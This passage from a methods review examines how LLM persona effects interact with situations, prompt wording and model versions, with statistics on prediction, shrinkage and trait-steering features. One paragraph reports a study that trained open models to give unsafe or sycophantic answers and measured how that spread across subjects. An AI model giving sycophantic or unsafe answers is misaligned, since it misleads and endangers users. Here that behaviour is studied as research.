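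Han and colleagues' four tasks suggest that having a practical goal does not in itself weaken the differences between personas. The judge saw clear differences in the art rescue, which had a definite goal, and weaker ones when the task was to comfort a distressed partner, which had no practical goal. The researchers attribute clear differences to cooperative settings, but they rated the comforting task as the most cooperative of the four. Situational strength may explain the results, since nearly everyone knows how to answer a friend who has failed an exam, whereas a debate about which painting to save leaves more room for personality to show. However, this explanation came after the results, and nobody had rated how strongly each task constrained behaviour.

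Behaviour complicates the picture further. The judge saw weaker persona differences in the refund dispute than in the rescue, but the agreeableness cue affected concessions about equally in both:

- In the dispute, agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40 per cent of the refund, and disagreeable ones less than 10 per cent for most of the conversation.
- In the rescue, the measure of concession was how far an agent had moved from its initial ranking of five artworks. Adopting the partner's opposite ranking would score 12. Agreeable agents reached 6 or 7, and disagreeable ones stayed below 3.

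Both gaps are around 30 percentage points when expressed as shares of the possible movement. The dispute may have made the two personas sound more alike but not act more alike.

The narrowing gap in SPACE's bargaining test fits the strength explanation, because a good offer makes the sensible choice obvious. The gap would also narrow if both versions stopped walking away, leaving no room for a difference. The payoff test fits the activation explanation better, because a calculated average should matter more to a model trained to prefer logic.

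Activation therefore has somewhat more support than a general effect of strength, mainly because the results differ so much between traits, but the question is far from settled. PsyAgentBench shows that a one-sentence cue can overwhelm a scenario altogether, so a weak situation effect may only mean that the cue was too strong. A decisive experiment would use milder high and low cues for all five traits and several scenarios for each type of task. Before any model was tested, independent raters would judge how strongly each scenario constrains behaviour and which traits could show in it.

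## Whether a measured pattern holds for new questions, wordings and models

A developer usually wants to know how a persona will behave in an untested negotiation, perhaps with a reworded cue or a newer model. A significant interaction shows that the pattern in the data is larger than chance would produce, but the estimated pattern may still predict these new cases poorly.

### Why a significant interaction can make predictions worse

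In the earlier design with ten personas, ten situations and two samples of each combination, we can predict a combination's score by adding the effects of its persona and its situation, with or without the estimated interaction effect for that combination. Leaving aside errors in the main effects, the prediction without the interaction is wrong by the true interaction effect, and the prediction with it is wrong by the noise in the estimate of that effect. Including the interaction therefore helps only if the true interaction effects vary more than the noise does.

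The *F* value for the interaction shows which of the two is larger:

*F* ≈ 1 + (variance of the true interaction effects / variance of the noise in their estimates)

Adding the estimated interactions to the additive prediction makes it more accurate when *F* is above about 2, but in this design the interaction is already significant at an *F* of about 1.4. For example, an *F* of 1.6 would have a *p*-value of about .01, yet adding the estimates would make the squared error two thirds larger than leaving them out. Shrinking each estimate towards zero before adding it, by multiplying it by 1 − 1/*F* (0.375 here), would make the squared error more than a third smaller than that of the additive prediction.

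This calculation applies to new samples from the same ten situations. Results for new situations are harder to predict, because part of each interaction may come from a situation's particular wording.

### Comparing two predictions

Suppose an experimenter uses the extraverted assistant's averages from one set of scenarios to predict its scores in new ones. The additive prediction uses only the overall average (3.45), the cue's main effect (1.1) and the effect of negotiating (−0.7). The other prediction also includes the interaction (−1.0), so it repeats the original averages. The last two columns give two possible results from new scenarios. All the numbers are invented.

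| Condition | Additive prediction | With the interaction | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, no cue | 3.25 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Chat, cue | 4.35 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Negotiation, no cue | 2.55 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Negotiation, cue | 3.65 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

In result A, the interaction has shrunk to −0.6. The prediction that includes the old interaction is off by 0.10 in every condition, compared with 0.15 for the additive prediction. In result B, the interaction is only −0.2, and including the old one raises the error from 0.05 to 0.20. When the main effects stay the same, including the old interaction improves the prediction if the new interaction is more than half as large.

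A test for interactions needs the sum of the separate effects as its baseline. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show that a criterion often used in bias audits can report interactions that don't exist. It counts an interaction when a model treats a combination of two identities more unusually than either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman will be 5 points from the reference in straight-line distance, further than either identity alone, and the criterion will count an interaction. The researchers built 150 datasets without interactions and tested 738 combinations in each. The usual criterion wrongly reported an average of 66.1 interactions per dataset, while a comparison with the additive prediction reported 0.09.

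### A procedure for testing predictions

The experimenter can test a pattern in five steps:

1. Divide the scenarios of each type into two groups at random. Every persona and every sample for a given scenario stays in the same group, since otherwise the test would include scenarios that had already influenced the estimates.
2. Estimate the effects from one group, and record the additive prediction and the prediction with the interaction.
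3. Run the other group and calculate the error of each prediction.
4. Change the wording of the persona cue, keep the model fixed and compare the predictions again.
5. Return to the original wording, change the model and repeat the comparison.

If the wording and the model change together and the pattern fails, either change could be the cause. In steps 4 and 5, it also helps to let one multiplier rescale all the predicted effects. If a new model reacts twice as strongly to every cue, the old pattern may still be correct apart from its size.

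### Predicting how training changes persona effects

Zhou and colleagues used much the same logic, but compared versions of a model instead of situations. They used seven pairs of open models, each with a base model and a version with further training: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Tülu 3 8B.

Each prompt gave the model one persona statement and a question with two options, A and B. The researchers measured a persona effect as the change in the log odds of choosing A when one attribute changed. They tested 57 attributes, from age and occupation to empathy and media habits, on three kinds of task: opinions, decisions and social judgements.

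They then asked how training had changed these effects. The simplest answer is that training multiplied every effect by the same number:

effect after training = *g* × effect before training

The alternative gives each combination of attribute and task its own multiplier, or gain, making 57 × 3 = 171 gains. More gains can never fit the original questions worse, so the researchers estimated them on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Their score was

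*Q*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared effects)

where a perfect prediction scores 1, and one point is 0.01. The table shows how many points separate gains added to the score of a single shared multiplier. The additive version builds each gain from one term for the attribute and one for the task, with no interaction between them. The interval is for the 171 separate gains and allows for testing seven pairs.

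| Model pair | Additive gains | 171 separate gains | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 2.61 | 3.10 | 1.34 to 4.32 |
| Tülu 3 | 1.82 | 2.11 | −0.09 to 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.15 to 2.07 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.81 | 1.13 | −0.33 to 2.15 |
| Qwen3 | 0.69 | 0.87 | −0.39 to 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.38 | 0.07 | −3.46 to 1.97 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −1.50 to 0.96 |

Only OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 improved significantly, and only OLMo-3 still did so with a chat format, reversed answer options and another 45 questions. Even then, its typical error fell by only about 4 per cent, from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds.

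The interaction between attribute and task contributed little to this improvement. In OLMo-3, the additive gains accounted for 2.61 of the 3.10 points. In Llama 3.1, using one gain per attribute and no task terms improved the score by 0.83 points, more than either version in the table. The intervals are too wide to rank the versions firmly, but the result fits the earlier warning that extra terms can add more noise than information.

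### Borrowing a pattern from another model

If the gains reflected a general effect of training on personas, gains from one model should help predict another. Zhou and colleagues tested all 42 ways of using one pair's gains to predict a different pair. Each prediction started from the target pair's own effects before training, and one multiplier could rescale the other pair's gains.

The borrowed gains predicted worse than a single shared multiplier fitted to the target in 40 of the 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. For OLMo-3, borrowed gains lowered the score by 1.8 points on average, while its own gains raised it by 3.1.

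A more flexible version could also reduce the differences between the borrowed gains, or ignore them altogether:

gain for the target = *u* + *v* × borrowed gain

With *v* = 0, the adjusted prediction uses a single shared multiplier. The adjustment removed all the significant losses, but its median advantage over the shared multiplier was only 0.03 points, and no advantage was significant in the more precise calculations. Nearly all the accuracy came from fitting the target's own data, so checking only that the adjusted prediction worked could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the pattern had transferred. For models such as OLMo-2, however, the failure is uninformative. OLMo-2's own separate gains did not improve predictions either, so a borrowed pattern had little to capture.

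Simpler relations can carry over between models. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models (7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba families) to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject. They measured how often the models did so on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, they fitted a line relating the two rates, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Lines fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth model's rates with a median *R*² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones, where 1 is perfect.

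This is easier than predicting 171 separate gains. Each line has only two parameters, and different training settings produced a wide range of rates, which makes a high *R*² easier to reach. There were also exceptions, such as the line for medical questions after training on extreme-sports advice, which had a slope of 0.16 in OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models. The personas came from training, so the result may not apply to cues in a prompt.

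### Rewording the prompt

Changes in wording can shift both questionnaire scores and patterns of persona effects. Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt from addressing the model as the persona to asking what a described respondent would choose. Gains fitted to the new wording scored 3.9 points higher than gains carried over from the old one in OLMo-3, and 0.8 points higher in Qwen3. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt weakened the old pattern less, and it still did better than a shared multiplier in four of the six pairs tested.

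They also ran a version that needs no base model, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a single deployed assistant. They used the persona effects measured under the old wording to predict the effects under the new wording, on new questions.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | Old effects, one multiplier | Separate gains for the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
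| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |

The figures are *Q*² scores. Rewording changed the overall strength of the effects in Qwen3, so a single multiplier corrected most of the error. In OLMo-3, rewording left the overall strength about the same but changed the relative sizes of the effects, which a single multiplier could not correct.

Correlating the old and new gains without subtracting the shared mean would have hidden the problem. Those correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, because nearly all the gains are positive and similar in size. When the researchers subtracted the mean, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

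A correlation computed without subtracting the mean can be misleading. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two gains are 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording, and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. This correlation is 0.98, even though the pattern has reversed. Predicting with the old gains produces about four times the squared error of using 1.0 for both. The same problem arises with personas and situations, so anyone comparing interaction patterns from two experiments should first remove the main effects, as Mischel and Shoda did with their camp data.

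Rewording may change one part of a pattern but not another. Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 fictional Indian people, and found interactions in 3.0 per cent of the identity combinations tested. In every model, the largest were between gender identity and sexual orientation. These interactions appeared in the same identity combinations after rewording, but their direction depended on the wording. An experimenter who checked only for the presence of an interaction would count this as a successful replication, even though predictions based on the original direction could be wrong.

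Adding more information about a persona can also change an effect. When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait statement inside a full character profile, it had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect on base models that it had on its own. Effects this small are sensitive to numerical precision, and a long profile changes both the content and the length of the prompt. Still, a cue tested as a single sentence needs retesting before it is used in a detailed character description.

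### How much to measure again

If a pattern fails under a new wording, the experimenter can update the estimates without repeating the whole study. Zhou and colleagues compared updates based on 8, 16, 32 and 64 questions per attribute in 12 settings, covering six model pairs and two new prompt templates. With eight questions, rescaling the old gains gave better predictions than estimating them all again in every setting. With 32 questions, estimating them again gave better predictions in 11 of the 12 settings.

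Shrinking the new estimates towards the old pattern typically gave better predictions than rescaling the old gains at every sample size, even with eight questions. But shrinking them towards one common gain worked about as well, so the old pattern added no detectable information. Sixteen questions per attribute required about 9,200 calls for each pair of models, partly because the study covered 57 attributes. An experiment with a few personas would need far fewer calls.

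These findings are only indirect evidence about how personas and situations interact. The gains are differences between versions of a model or wordings of a prompt, and the three kinds of task are broad categories of question, not situations with a partner, a goal and stakes. The answers were also forced choices between two options. A direct test would estimate how each persona's effect differs between chats and negotiations, then check whether that estimate predicts the difference in new scenarios of both types.

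### When the best persona text depends on the model

An experiment that tests more than one model may show that the way of writing a persona that works best in one model does worse in another.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested twelve models with each of four ways of writing a persona. The simplest listed age, sex, education and income. The others added a life story, general attitudes to security and privacy, or attitudes tailored to the study being simulated. They scored from 0 to 100 how well the simulated participants reproduced 30 published findings about people.

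Averaged over all the models, the four methods scored almost the same, between 58.7 and 59.5. But replacing the simple list with tailored personas raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6, an interaction of 14 points. A developer who chose a method by testing it on one of these models could therefore lower the other's score.

Tailored personas were the best method for tests of behaviour (58.6) but the worst for tests of attitudes (54.5, compared with 71.9 for personas with general security attitudes). On the attitude tests, tailored personas lowered the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning from 67.6 to 40.4 but raised GPT-4.1 Nano's from 78.6 to 81.9.

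Li and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, arguing that they could make any difference significant by running more simulations. That is a fair objection to treating each simulated answer as independent, but more simulations would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tests. With the simple personas, scores on individual tests had a standard deviation of about 27 points, so an average over 30 tests has a standard error of about 5. Comparing methods on the same tests removes some of that uncertainty. But the attitude scores come from only four tests, and the contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini is a striking example picked from twelve models. These differences could easily shrink with new tests.

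One test shows how the persona text can hide a situation's effect. The question was whether people give more truthful information when a website displays a link to its privacy policy. Describing general privacy attitudes in the persona pushed the rate of false information to at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. With tailored personas, the rate fell from 100 of 100 without the link to 21 of 100 with it.

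The scores measure how closely simulations match human studies, not how strongly a persona expresses a trait. Researchers studying traits should still test a cue on more than one model, and report its effect in each, before recommending it for general use.

### Features inside the model

A trait effect is less likely to depend on the wording of one prompt if the same internal mechanism changes behaviour across many scenarios. Zhang and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

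For each trait, the researchers used 500 pairs of texts describing opposite reactions to the same situation. They kept features that were active much more often for one reaction than the other, then strengthened or reversed each feature to see whether the model's answers changed as expected. The extraversion feature was active for 429 of the extraverted reactions and 110 of the introverted ones, a difference of 319. After paraphrasing, the counts were 446 and 148, a difference of 298. Other features were less stable. For neuroticism, the difference fell from 274 to 151.

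The researchers then tested the chosen features on TRAIT, using scenarios separate from those in which they had found the features. The table shows the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose the high-trait option.

| Trait | Feature reversed | Unchanged model | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
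| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

The shifts for extraversion and neuroticism are good evidence that these features affect choices beyond the original texts. The evidence for openness is weak because the whole range is under 3 percentage points.

Each percentage is an average over situations, so it does not show whether a feature works consistently across them. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the percentage of extraverted choices by 21.5 points. The increase could have been about that large in every type of situation, or 43 points in half of them and zero in the rest. Extraverted choices could also have become less common in a few. Zhang and colleagues describe the expression of traits as consistent across contexts, but showing this would require knowing the shift for each type of situation and how much those shifts vary.

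### Neurons whose role changes with the topic

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined situations separately by sorting questions into 30 topics, such as family, music and philosophy. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to express opposite ends of each Big Five trait. They counted a neuron, one of the small units inside the model, as a persona neuron for a topic if how often it was active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

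Different topics produced different sets of persona neurons. On a map of these sets, the most distant topics for one trait were about as far apart as different traits. This suggests that a persona cue acts through partly different neurons depending on the topic. But some neurons will cross a fixed threshold by chance, and comparing the most distant of 30 topics exaggerates the typical difference. Answers also clustered by topic, which the researchers interpret as stable patterns of behaviour in each situation. The clusters may partly reflect subject matter, since answers about music resemble one another whatever the persona.

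A better test is whether knowing the topic helps to control the model on new questions. Wei and colleagues built IRIS, a method that finds the topics most similar to a new question and adjusts the neurons associated with them. They compared it with NPTI, an earlier method that uses the same neurons for every topic. GPT-4o rated how strongly Llama-3-8B-Instruct expressed each trait, on a combined scale from 2 to 10. IRIS averaged 9.59 on one set of questions and 9.26 on a more varied set, compared with 9.43 and 9.09 for NPTI.

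Topic information therefore seems to help, but only by about 0.17 points, and not for every trait. On the first set, IRIS scored lower than NPTI for agreeableness (9.36 against 9.64) and conscientiousness (9.09 against 9.25). Both methods also scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a larger difference.

The averages again hide differences between situations. With IRIS, questions about history and nostalgia brought out much less neuroticism than other topics, at 1.64 standard deviations below average. Wei and colleagues suggest that factual topics produce calmer answers. However, the varied set had only 90 questions per trait, or about three per topic. With so few, noise alone would probably push the most extreme of 30 topics at least 0.8 standard deviations from the average, and most of the extremes they list are close to that or smaller. The history result is large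 enough to justify a follow-up with new history questions, to test whether the topic itself or these particular questions lowered neuroticism.
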